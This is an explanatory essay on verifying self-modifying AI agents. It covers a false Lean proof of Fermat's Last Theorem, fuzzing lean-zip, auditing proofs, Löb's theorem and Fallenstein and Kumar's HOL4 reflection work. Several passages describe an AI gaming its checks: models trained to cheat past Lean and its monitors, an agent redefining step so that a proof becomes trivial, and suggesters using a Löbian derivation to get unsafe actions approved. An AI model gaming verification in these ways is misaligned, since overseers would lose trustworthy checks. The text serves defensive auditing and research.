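In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a false proof that needed no kernel bug. It used a Lean function for extracting parts of strings, whose logical definition disagreed with its faster compiled version. For a one-byte extract at an enormously large position, the definition gave the empty string but the compiled code returned the whole original. The command *native_decide* lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. The company's researchers used it to prove that the empty string equals a non-empty one, and from there proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with 13 million lines of Lean for Claude's real proof.

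Anyone who listed the axioms behind the short proof would have noticed the trick, because *native_decide* adds one. A mathematician can refuse proofs that use it. Someone who runs a gate written in Lean has a harder problem, because the gate runs as compiled code even if its proof never uses *native_decide*. If the compiled version of a string function differs from its definition, the theorem describes a different program from the one that runs. This mismatch required a position far beyond the end of any real path, so it probably would not have affected a path check, but another mismatch might.

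People disagree about how long a false proof could go unnoticed. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas. Max bets that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but is flawed, and that experts who examine it will take at least 48 hours to find out. He argues that AI companies train models to get proofs past Lean, that such training regularly teaches models to cheat, and that a model that learns to fool both the kernel and its monitors could probably fool people too.

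Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he doubts that a cheat would survive inspection. The malformed declaration in the Collatz proof, for example, causes an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary source code and runs it again. The exported proof is also inert data, so experts can examine it with any tool they like without running the attacker's code, and the attacker has to fool every tool they try. This seems right for a short proof of a famous theorem, which attracts many experts, but a proof about one company's gate may never have a second reader.

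### lean-zip

Bugs can also escape a correct proof and a correct kernel if they are in the software that surrounds the verified code. The best-documented case is lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct without human help. One of the main theorems, slightly abridged, is:

```
theorem zlib_decompressSingle_compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
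    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
  decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data
```

For any data smaller than one gibibyte, and at any compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing it returns the original. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this, so the other proofs, about the DEFLATE format and the checksum, matter too. A later version, which Lean developers presented in June 2026, replaces the fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses, and the theorem covers any data up to that size.

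The theorem covers files that lean-zip compressed itself, but an attacker can write a file that no compressor would produce. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on Gopinathan's blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes what happened when he tried this. Gopinathan removed the theorems, the documentation and the optional links to the C version of zlib, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. Claude then attacked the library with 16 fuzzers running in parallel for about 19 hours, several tools that detect memory errors, and 48 malicious files it wrote by hand, modelled on past zlib vulnerabilities.

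Claude had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code after more than 105 million runs. Without knowing about the proofs, it rated the library among the most memory-safe it had analysed. But four inputs caused crashes, which revealed two bugs.

One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime calculates that it needs 24 + n bytes of memory, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The addition uses 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is 23. The runtime sets aside 23 bytes and then lets the program read up to n bytes into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this if it listed the size of its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The bug affected every version of Lean up to then, and a fix was awaiting review when Gopinathan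 wrote the post.

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. The code tried to allocate as much memory as the size stated in the file, without checking that size, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes crashed the program. The standard *unzip* tool first compares the stated size with the actual size of the file.

The same two weaknesses could affect the log example. A policy chooses the path and contents of every write, so it can send the gate extreme inputs just as an attacker can send lean-zip a strange file. If a long path triggered an overflow in the gate's runtime, the policy might take over the gate and write to the log. A gate compiled with CakeML is safer here because the compiler's proof also covers the runtime's memory management. The code that turns the policy's requests into Read and Write still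 needs its own proof, or at least thorough fuzzing.

### How to audit a machine-checked proof

An auditor who receives a finished proof from an agent should first rebuild it from source, using known versions of the proof assistant and its libraries. The rebuild should happen in a sandbox because a proof script can run arbitrary code. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), which contains an Isabelle proof about a cryptographic protocol, gives the exact Isabelle and library releases and a command that rebuilds everything from scratch.

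The next thing to look for is a placeholder, a command that makes the proof assistant accept a statement without proof. People use placeholders to postpone the difficult parts of a proof, and an agent can leave one behind by mistake or on purpose. A text search finds most of them, but it can miss one in an imported library or one that a metaprogram inserts. The auditor should therefore also ask the proof assistant what the final theorem depends on:

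| System | Common placeholder | How to list what a theorem depends on |
|---|---|---|
| HOL4 | `cheat` | Display the theorem's tags, which record any unproved step |
| HOL Light | `CHEAT_TAC` | `axioms()`, which lists every axiom in the session |
| Isabelle/HOL | `sorry` | `thm_oracles`, plus a search for `axiomatization` |
| Lean | `sorry` | `#print axioms` |
| Rocq | `Admitted` | `Print Assumptions` |

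The list should contain only the standard axioms. HOL Light has three, and Lean also has three: *propext*, *Classical.choice* and *Quot.sound*. A fourth axiom in the list showed that the short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was not genuine. Any other entry needs an explanation, and sometimes there is a good one, such as a deliberate assumption about the hardware.

The auditor should then export the proof and check it with at least one other kernel. Lean has several, and a public site called the kernel arena tests them against one another. Rechecking a proof doesn't take long. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports that kiota, a kernel written from scratch in Rust, checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 37 minutes. HOL4 and HOL Light can export proofs in a shared format called OpenTheory, and Oskar Abrahamsson has built a verified checker that reads it. The Collatz case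 is a reason to use current versions and to avoid kernels that borrow code from the original.

None of these checks will detect a true theorem about the wrong thing. The auditor has to compare the final statement with the intended one, including every definition it uses. Suppose an agent leaves the statement of *run_log* exactly as the owner wrote it but changes one definition:

step policy s = s

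Now no request ever does anything, so the log never changes and the proof is trivial. The proof uses no placeholder or extra axiom, and every kernel will accept it. Comparator guards against this if the owner's trusted file contains the definitions as well as the theorem. For theorems with assumptions, the auditor should also ask for a proof that some realistic case satisfies them. The GKR paper includes such a check for its Isabelle assumptions, and marks each result as fully machine-checked, partly machine-checked or proved only on paper.

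Finally, the auditor must check whether the program on the owner's machine is the one in the theorem. With CakeML, the theorem is about a specific list of bytes, so the auditor only has to compare files. With Lean, the program also depends on a compiler and runtime that the theorem doesn't cover, and the auditor can only test them. For the gate, those tests should include very long paths, enormous claimed sizes and malformed requests, all sent through the interface the policy will use.

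## Why an agent cannot simply trust its own proofs

The log theorem assumes that the gate never changes. But today's gate could be too slow or too strict for next year's agent, and agents are good at writing code, so an owner may want to let the agent replace it. Suppose the model gets one more kind of request, Upgrade g π, where g is the code of a new gate and π is a proof that g is safe. The old gate checks π and, if it is valid, hands over to g. How hard this arrangement is to verify depends on how much g may change.

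### A fixed checker and a replaceable one

Suppose first that g may change only the decisions about reads and writes. The code that checks proofs and installs upgrades must stay the same, which the gate can confirm by comparing the two versions. "Safe" then means that g refuses every write to the log's file. To extend the log theorem to upgrades, the engineer must show that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that valid proofs have true conclusions. The second claim is a reflection principle, a statement of the form "if φ is provable in this system, then φ". The engineer proves both claims once, before the agent starts, and can use a stronger logic than the checker's, as Harrison did for HOL Light. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes the same arrangement for an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file.

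Now suppose g may also change the upgrade code, perhaps to install a faster checker. It is no longer enough for g to refuse writes to the log, because g could later install a gate that allows them. "Safe" has to mean that g protects the log, and so does every later gate that descends from it. The agent must prove this without knowing which upgrades g will approve. The natural argument is short:

1. g installs a gate only after checking a proof that the gate is safe.
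2. Whatever has a valid proof is true.
3. So every gate that g installs is safe.

Line 2 is the reflection principle again, but now the agent needs it inside π, in the logic that the checker accepts. Every later gate will also need the principle when it approves a successor.

The agent can't avoid line 2 by predicting everything g will do, because an agent that could predict every choice of a smarter successor would already be as smart. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who call this the Vingean principle. They call reliable reasoning about a successor in abstract terms Vingean reflection.

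### The suggester and the verifier

Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, describe a design for an agent that acts only on proofs:

```
agent (observation, default) =
    run the suggester to get (command, proof)
    if verify (observation, default, command, proof) then command
    else default
```

The suggester can be as complicated as its designers like, and nobody has to trust it. It proposes a command, which may be to build a successor, along with a proof that the command is no worse than a default. The verifier is a small, trusted program that checks the proof. In the log example, if the suggester proposes to empty the log and attaches a nonsensical proof, the verifier rejects it and the agent falls back on the default, which is to do nothing. As long as the default is safe, a bad suggester can make the agent useless but not unsafe.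 A safe default is easy to arrange for a log file but much harder for an aircraft.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies the same idea to a programming language whose programs can modify their own interpreter. A gate accepts a modification only with a Lean proof that it extends the language without changing existing behaviour. The gate accepts a change that lets numbers act as multiplying functions, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numeric result, because no such proof exists. Programs can also change the gate's policy, but only through another gate one level up, so no gate checks changes to itself. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

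A verifier like this will reject some good upgrades, and no design can avoid that without accepting some bad ones. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in Lean that no verifier that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Given any such verifier, they construct an upgrade that runs the verifier on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either decision is wrong. If the agent falls back to rejection by default, it errs by rejecting good upgrades.

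### Löb's theorem

Let T be the logic whose proofs the verifier accepts, and write □φ for "φ has a proof in T". The agent needs T to prove □φ → φ. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows what happens if it does:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can trust its own proofs of a statement only if it can already prove that statement.

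The derivation uses three conditions, which hold for any ordinary system that includes arithmetic and has proofs a machine can check:

- **Necessitation:** if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and T can carry it out.
- **Axiom K:** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of each, one more step gives a proof of ψ.
- **Axiom 4:** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation carried out inside T.

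It also needs a sentence that refers to its own provability. Gödel's methods supply, for any φ, a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. In English, ψ is "if this sentence is provable, then φ". T can then prove each of these lines:

```
 1.  ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)          choice of ψ
 2.  □(ψ → (□ψ → φ))       necessitation on line 1
 3.  □ψ → □(□ψ → φ)        axiom K on line 2
 4.  □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ)       axiom K on line 3
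 5.  □ψ → □□ψ              axiom 4
 6.  □ψ → □φ               lines 4 and 5
 7.  □φ → φ                the reflection principle for φ
 8.  □ψ → φ                lines 6 and 7
 9.  ψ                     lines 1 and 8
10.  □ψ                    necessitation on line 9
11.  φ                     lines 8 and 10
```

The first six lines hold whether or not T has a reflection principle. Line 7 is that principle, and lines 8 to 11 depend on it. If φ is "false", line 7 amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and line 11 is a proof of "false", which gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

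Now let φ be "emptying the log is safe". An agent that accepts the reflection principle for its own full system has line 7 for every φ, including this one. Its suggester can attach the eleven lines to a request to empty the log, and the verifier will find every step valid and approve the request. Since the derivation uses no facts about the log, the same steps can prove that any other action is safe, or that emptying the log is unsafe. The fault is in the reflection principle rather than the verifier, so a second verifier would accept the proof too.

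Let T₀ be HOL, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₁ is harmless if T₀ is sound, because the new axiom covers only proofs in T₀, and those can't use the new axiom. The eleven lines need a full reflection principle, which also covers proofs that use the principle itself.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which many models in game theory and computer science rely on, become inconsistent if they allow sentences like ψ. It proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

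Löb's theorem also affects agents that work together. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that builds an assistant to look for proofs in the machine's own logic. If the assistant reports that it has proved an action safe, the machine can't act on the report alone, because it can't infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable. It has to ask for the proof and check every line, even though it knows how the check will turn out. This works for a proof that exists and is short enough to read, but an agent can't check proofs that its successor hasn't written yet.

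Weaver shows that letting the machine act whenever it proves either A or "A is provable" does not fully fix the problem. For example, the machine may be unable to act because it can prove "A is true or A is provable" but neither half. He instead adds a predicate, "assertible", which roughly means that a statement has a perfect justification. His system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. It avoids contradiction by not assuming that every statement is true or false, and by having no rule that leads from "assertible" to "true". If the original axioms are sound, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, or that such a statement is assertible. But the agent then concludes only that the new gate's safety is assertible, and its designers have to decide, outside the system, that this is good enough to act on.

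### Descending trust

The step from T₀ to T₁ can be repeated. T₂ is T₁ plus the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on. Kumar and Fallenstein's example starts from T₁₀₀.

Version 0 of the agent accepts proofs in T₁₀₀. Its proposed successor, version 1, accepts only proofs in T₉₉. The three-line argument now works because version 1 installs only gates that T₉₉ proves safe, and T₁₀₀ has the axiom that whatever T₉₉ proves is true. Version 1 can install a version 2 that accepts proofs in T₉₈, and the chain continues down to version 100, which accepts proofs in T₀. T₀ has no reflection axiom, so version 100 can't use the argument to approve a successor.

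The agent therefore gets 100 self-modifications, which last a little over three months at one a day. After that, it can still install a gate that has no upgrade code, since T₀ may be able to prove directly that such a gate refuses writes to the log, but that would be the last upgrade.

Starting from T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ would postpone the end, but someone still has to choose the number in advance. Descending trust also gives each version a weaker logic than the one before, so the latest version can prove the least even though it is presumably the most capable.

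Telling the agent to trust its successors creates a different problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose the owner wants the agent to back up the log at some point. Each version concludes that its successor will do it, so it can safely leave the job undone. If every version does this, the log never gets backed up. With descending trust, the versions can't keep putting the job off forever, because version 100 can't rely on a successor.

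### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar have implemented another answer in HOL4, called model polymorphism. Every version uses the same logic, and a variable κ takes the place of the fixed number. The method needs two definitions:

- *Safe κ v* means that version v, and any later versions it permits, protect the log for κ updates. *Safe 0 v* covers only v itself, up to its first replacement.
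- *Strong κ* means that there is a tower of κ universes of sets, each large enough to interpret all of HOL and each containing the one below. *Strong 0* asks for essentially nothing beyond ordinary HOL.

The agent may install v only with a proof of this statement:

∀κ. Strong κ ⇒ Safe κ v

The reflection principle is that if this statement is provable, then:

∀κ. Strong (κ + 1) ⇒ Safe κ v

To see why, suppose there are κ + 1 universes. The top one provides an interpretation of HOL in which the other κ still exist. A provable statement is true in every interpretation, so "Strong κ ⇒ Safe κ v" is true in this one, and therefore v is safe for κ updates. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the principle's conclusion is slightly weaker than what the agent proved, since it assumes one more universe.

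Under descending trust, losses like this add up until the agent can't continue. Here each update also shortens by one the period that the next version has to cover, and the two changes cancel. Suppose the owner wants to know whether the first version, v0, is safe for two updates:

1. Assume *Strong 2*. The engineer has proved directly that v0 protects the log until its first replacement. v0 installs v1 only with a proof of "∀κ. Strong κ ⇒ Safe κ v1". The reflection principle uses up one universe and gives *Safe 1 v1*. So v0 is safe for two updates.
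2. The proof about v1 follows the same steps with each number reduced by one. Assume *Strong 1*. v1 protects the log until its replacement and installs v2 only with a proof of the same statement about v2. The reflection principle gives *Safe 0 v2*, so v1 is safe for one update.

κ has now reached 0, but only in the owner's calculation. v2 passed the same test as v1, and its proof covers every κ, so it can still install v3. To cover a thousand updates, the owner starts the calculation at 1,000 without changing the agent. Under descending trust, by contrast, version 2 can only ever use T₉₈. The argument for v0 also works for every κ, so v0 meets the standard it sets for its successors and could approve an exact copy of itself.

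To conclude that the log survives any number of updates, the owner has to make a stronger assumption, that *Strong κ* holds for every κ. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this is true in a model of set theory with a Mahlo cardinal, an extremely large kind of infinity. Set theorists often assume that Mahlo cardinals exist, but the usual axioms, if consistent, can't prove it. The owner can't avoid some assumption of this kind, because by Gödel's theorem the logic used to justify the agent always needs stronger assumptions than the agent's own proofs do.

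The method also limits what the owner can ask for. It suits requirements that hold or fail within a given number of updates, such as never changing the log. "Back up the log eventually" is harder, because a backup could still come after any number of updates without one. *Embedded Agency* adds that results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited kinds of decision-making, such as aiming for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one.

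If the agent only needs a faster checker, it may not need a reflection principle. Before Milawa switches to a new checker, it requires a proof that everything provable by the new checker is also provable by the old one. This proof does not have to show that what the checkers prove is true.

Agents might also avoid the obstacle by not insisting on proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which such an agent would preserve its goals through self-modification, which Armstrong's observation alone doesn't show. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system for making heuristic estimates might also be able to trust itself, but nobody yet understands such a system well enough to check. Fallenstein and Soares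 thought real agents were unlikely to act entirely on proofs. They studied proofs because they were the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

### Gödel machines, with and without proofs

The log example needs only a proof that an upgrade is safe. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a program that would also prove each upgrade useful. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code and a measure of success called utility. One part works on the program's task while another searches for proofs about possible rewrites. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the condition, a rewrite can go ahead only if the search proves that making it now gives higher utility than continuing to search for a different one. Once the program finds a valid proof, it hands control to the new code, which may replace almost everything,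 including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal because the proof already covers the option of waiting for a better one. It is optimal only relative to the axioms, though, and the machine will miss any improvement it can't prove. Löb's theorem makes some improvements especially hard to prove. The machine might be able to show by direct calculation that a faster subroutine is worth having. But if a rewrite changes how the machine will judge later rewrites, it has to show that those later judgements will be good, and the natural argument for that again uses the reflection principle.

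For language-model agents, even simple changes cannot be proved beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help or confuse the model, and the only practical way to find out is to try it. The system described in the paper therefore replaces proof with benchmark tests. It began with one simple agent, built around a fixed language model, and ran for 80 rounds. In each round, an agent studied the logs of its own test results, chose a feature to add and edited its own code. The system then tested the new agent and kept it in an archive if it ran and could still edit code. Weaker agents stayed in the archive too, since their descendants might do better. The score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks in existing code repositories, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

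Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. They instead pool the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 12 of 40, while B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 30 of 40. The Darwin machine would tend to favour A, but the pooled rates are 36% for A and 68% for B. Wang and colleagues prove that a system could imitate a Gödel machine if it knew exactly how well an agent's descendants would do, under assumptions that include repeatable tests and proofs that use no resources. Their system only estimates this from test results, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. It solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later result of 78.3% on the same number of tasks, but with a different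 language model, which may explain much of the gain.

Tests can mislead an agent over a long series of upgrades. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can reliably detect improvements in a score it can compute within a time limit, but they also construct a series of upgrades in which that score rises every time while true performance falls. A proof-based agent can have the same problem if its specification is wrong.

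The Darwin machine also keeps part of itself fixed. Its agents can't change how the system maintains the archive or chooses which agent to modify next. Newer systems relax this kind of restriction. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes one of them, HyperAgents, as making the mechanism that directs self-improvement editable. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which replaces its evaluator from time to time, but only with one that does better on a trusted set of examples. Those examples then need protecting, because an agent that could edit them could install an evaluator that approves anything.

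An owner who only wants to protect the log can avoid Löb's theorem by keeping the gate fixed and letting the agent rewrite everything else. The log theorem holds for every policy, including one that stores its own code in the files it reads and keeps changing that code. The owner could run a Darwin machine behind the gate and use benchmarks to decide which agents to keep. A bad choice might waste months of computing time, but it could not change the log as long as the gate's own code is somewhere the agent can't write.

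## Formalising a self-modifying agent in HOL4, and what it cost

Model polymorphism offers a justification on paper for an owner who wants the agent to replace its whole gate, including the upgrade code. A working agent also needs the reflection principle proved as a theorem about actual definitions in a proof assistant. Fallenstein and Kumar proved the theorem in HOL4 in 2015. Kumar then led a project to build a small agent that would use it, and in 2017 he estimated how much work was left.

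### Inner HOL and outer HOL

People can use HOL to state and prove theorems about what HOL itself can prove. Fallenstein and Kumar call the logic they work in outer HOL and the logic they describe inner HOL. Inner HOL is data inside outer HOL, much as a programmer can write a Python interpreter in Python.

Take the expression Suc x, where Suc is the function that adds 1 to a number. In outer HOL, Suc x is a number. Its counterpart in inner HOL is a syntax tree:

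```
Comb (Const "Suc" (Fun Num Num)) (Var "x" Num)
```

In the syntax tree for Suc x, written ⌜Suc x⌝, *Comb* applies a function to an argument, *Const* marks a constant and gives its type, and *Var* marks a variable. You can count the tree's symbols or check whether a proof ends with it, but you can't add 1 to it. A simple ML function produces the tree from the original expression.

Proofs in inner HOL are about trees such as ⌜φ⌝. Kumar and colleagues had already shown that inner HOL is sound, so if its rules can derive ⌜φ⌝, then ⌜φ⌝ is true in every interpretation. But an interpretation only assigns sets to the names in a tree, and the owner wants to know φ, a statement in outer HOL about the log. In inner HOL, "Suc" is just a name, and an interpretation could make it mean "double". Most of the work in the 2015 paper went into building an interpretation in which every name means what it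 means in outer HOL.

### Copying outer HOL into a universe of sets

Let µ be the type of all the sets available to interpretations. For each ordinary type, such as the numbers, Fallenstein and Kumar need a function, *to_inner*, that sends each member of the type to a set that represents it.

The formalisation doesn't specify which set represents the number 6. It requires only that different numbers get different sets, and that these sets are exactly the members of some larger set in µ, a condition called *wf_to_inner*. It uses HOL's choice operator, which picks an object with a given property if one exists, to get a function that meets this condition. It also tags each set with the name of the type, so that a number and a list can never be represented by the same set.

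Truth values and functions need separate treatment because HOL's semantics already fixes which sets represent them. The copy of a function decodes its input, applies the original function and encodes the result. For example, the copy of Suc maps the set representing 6 to the set representing 7.

One type, µ, can't have a copy, because the copy would have to fit the whole universe of sets into a single member of that universe, which is impossible. The method therefore can't handle any statement that mentions µ, which later caused problems.

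### The certificate theorem for Suc x

For almost any expression in outer HOL, Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves a certificate theorem, which says that the expression and its tree have matching meanings. For Suc x, the conclusion is:

termsem s i v ⌜Suc x⌝ = to_inner Num (Suc x)

The function *termsem* works out the meaning of a tree. It needs a signature s, which lists the available names and their types, an interpretation i, which gives the names their meanings, and a valuation v, which gives values to the variables. The equation says that the meaning of the tree ⌜Suc x⌝ is the set that represents the number x + 1. The theorem has seven conditions:

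| | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | good_context mem s i | The membership relation on µ obeys the axioms of set theory, and s and i are well formed |
| 2 | wf_to_inner (to_inner Num) | The numbers have a faithful copy in µ |
| 3 | lookup s "Suc" = Some (Fun Num Num) | In inner HOL, "Suc" is a function from numbers to numbers |
| 4 | lookup s "num" = Some 0 | "num" is a type with no parameters, whereas "list" has one |
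| 5 | i "num" [ ] = range (to_inner Num) | The type "num" stands for the set of copied numbers |
| 6 | i "Suc" [ ] = fun_to_inner … Suc | The name "Suc" stands for the copy of the real successor function |
| 7 | v ("x", Num) = to_inner Num x | The variable "x" has the copy of x as its value |

Suppose x is 6. By condition 7, the value of the variable in the tree is the set for 6. By condition 6, "Suc" sends that set to the set for 7, which is what the conclusion requires. Condition 6 also excludes the interpretation in which "Suc" means "double".

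The software builds the theorem from the leaves of the tree upwards. It first proves one certificate for Suc and another for x, then combines them with a general theorem about applying a function to an argument. Myreen and Owens's translator works in much the same way, but connects HOL4 functions to CakeML programs instead of trees.

The software must then build an interpretation that meets the conditions. It starts from an interpretation supplied by the soundness proof, which covers only HOL's basic constants, and replays the definitions behind the input expression. For each new name, it adjusts the interpretation so that the name stands for the copy of the original, and proves that the adjusted interpretation satisfies the definition. This is always possible because the definition is true in outer HOL, but it requires another certificate theorem each time.

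Condition 2 reduces to assumptions about the basic infinite type *ind* and any type variables in the input. HOL users define every new type as part of an older one, so a faithful copy of the older type gives a copy of the new one. The automation is about 1,800 lines of ML, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script.

### From "provable" to "true"

Let φ be the statement ∀t. Safe t 0. The method works for any property Safe with two arguments, so Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a trivial one for illustration, in which *Safe t v* means that v isn't t + 1. Then φ says that 0 is not the successor of any number. The argument has five lines:

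```
1.  inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝                     assumption
2.  the meaning of ⌜φ⌝ is True               soundness
3.  the meaning of ⌜φ⌝ is the copy of φ      certificate theorem
4.  the copy of φ is True                    lines 2 and 3
5.  φ                                        only a true statement has True as its copy
```

The first four lines are about trees and sets. The last line is an ordinary statement in outer HOL, and the owner can use it like any other theorem.

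The software can produce the result "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true" even when φ is false. For example, ∀t. Safe t 1 is false because it fails at t = 0, where 1 = t + 1. The result still holds for this φ, and it implies that inner HOL has no proof of φ.

An agent can't list its possible successors in advance, so it needs one theorem that covers every value of v. Fallenstein and Kumar get this theorem by adding a function that turns a number into the tree for its numeral. For v = 1, the function inserts the tree ⌜Suc 0⌝ in place of v. By the theorem, whenever inner HOL proves the statement for a particular value of v, the statement is true for that value.

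### Why the proof assumes a strongly inaccessible cardinal

All this depends on the axioms of set theory holding in µ. HOL can't prove that they do, so condition 1 assumes it. Fallenstein and Kumar replace the list of axioms with one assumption that set theorists have long studied, that µ has the size of a strongly inaccessible cardinal.

A cardinal is a size that a set can have. The size of the natural numbers is a useful comparison, because finite steps can't reach it from below. If a set has n members, it has 2ⁿ subsets, which is still a finite number. Combining finitely many finite sets also gives a finite set. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is out of reach in the same two ways, but it is larger than the size of the natural numbers:

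- If a set is smaller than the cardinal, so is the collection of all its subsets. Set theorists call this being a strong limit.
- If you combine fewer sets than the cardinal, each smaller than the cardinal, the result is also smaller. Set theorists call this being regular.

A universe of this size is large enough to contain every type that HOL can build from *ind*. Fallenstein and Kumar proved in HOL4 that if µ is strongly inaccessible, it has a membership relation that satisfies their axioms.

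They acknowledge that HOL needs less than this. They chose the stronger assumption because it is a familiar one, and deriving their axioms from it is some evidence that they wrote the axioms correctly. The resulting reflection principle is:

strongly_inaccessible µ ∧ ind ≺ µ ⇒ (inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝ ⇒ φ)

The sign ≺ means "is smaller than". Löb's theorem doesn't cause a contradiction here, because only outer HOL assumes that µ is strongly inaccessible.

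### Using the principle more than once

That difference is also a limitation. Approving successors requires reasoning about gates that will themselves use reflection, so the proof inside inner HOL needs a large universe too. Choosing a φ that begins "if µ is strongly inaccessible, then …" does not solve this, because that φ mentions µ, which has no copy, and the software then adds the assumption that µ is smaller than µ. No universe satisfies that assumption, so the theorem is vacuous.

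According to MIRI's *New paper*, the most important difficulty that the earlier theory hadn't revealed came from HOL's polymorphism, its use of type variables such as µ. Using a second type variable, ν, for the inner universe avoids an impossible assumption. Inner HOL can then assume that ν is strongly inaccessible, but outer HOL must assume that both ν and µ are strongly inaccessible and that ν is smaller than µ. Outer HOL always needs one more large universe than inner HOL.

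Fallenstein and Kumar turned this into a hierarchy with a predicate called LCA:

```
LCA 0 P        ⇔  ind fits inside P
LCA (n + 1) P  ⇔  P is strongly inaccessible, and some smaller
                  subset Q of P satisfies LCA n Q
```

LCA 2 µ, for example, says that µ is strongly inaccessible and contains a smaller strongly inaccessible set, which in turn contains a still smaller set with room for *ind*. This is the precise form of the tower of universes that model polymorphism needs. Their final theorem is:

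```
∀v. inner HOL proves ⌜∀t. LCA t µ ⇒ Safe t v⌝  ⇒
    ∀t. LCA (t + 1) µ ⇒ Safe t v
```

This is the principle that lets an old version approve v, with *LCA* in place of *Strong*. As before, *Safe t v* means that v and its successors behave safely for t updates.

Take t = 3 and assume LCA 4 µ. Then µ contains a smaller universe Q that satisfies LCA 3 Q. The µ inside the corner quotes is only a name in a tree, so it can stand for Q in the interpretation used for the proof. The condition ⌜LCA 3 µ⌝ is true in this interpretation, so by soundness ⌜Safe 3 v⌝ is too, and Safe 3 v follows by the certificate theorem. A different t may need a different interpretation, or model, which is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from.

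Open Philanthropy, which was considering a grant to MIRI, asked several experts to assess the paper. In its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer said that, as far as they knew, the paper's system was the first to support reflective reasoning to any depth in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer guessed that the implementation took less than a year of combined work, but that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project.

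The same reviewer had two reservations. Nobody had used the theorem to verify an actual self-updating program, so it might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict. There also didn't seem to be a proof checker that could run inside HOL. The second gap was probably smaller than it looked, since Kumar and colleagues had already written and verified the functions of a HOL kernel. But the 2015 paper doesn't connect that kernel to the reflection theorem, and an agent would need both.

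### The Botworld project

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on risks from AI, gave Kumar $36,750 for the next step. Kumar and Fallenstein proposed to implement toy agents that reason about modifying themselves. They wanted to find the difficulties and to encourage proof assistant developers to support this kind of reasoning.

The agents were to run in Botworld, a cellular automaton that Soares and Fallenstein had designed earlier. It is a grid that contains robots and whose cells change according to fixed rules. As MIRI explains, most formal models of agents put the agent outside its environment and connect the two only through inputs and outputs. In Botworld, a robot's computations are part of the grid, and robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another.

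In Botworld, a proof that an agent is safe has to consider what could happen to the agent's own program. The log model leaves this out. Its gate isn't stored in any file, so no request can damage it.

Kumar formalised Botworld in HOL4, with robots that run CakeML programs. The task was to construct a robot that can rewrite itself into another provably safe robot with the same overall design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that some particular robot is never destroyed. That design was the suggester and verifier. In January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein reported this progress:

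| Component | State |
|---|---|
| CakeML, with a formal specification and a verified compiler | Done |
| Translation from HOL4 functions to CakeML programs | Done |
| Translation from HOL4 statements to Candle's logic | Done |
| Candle, the verified theorem prover | In progress |
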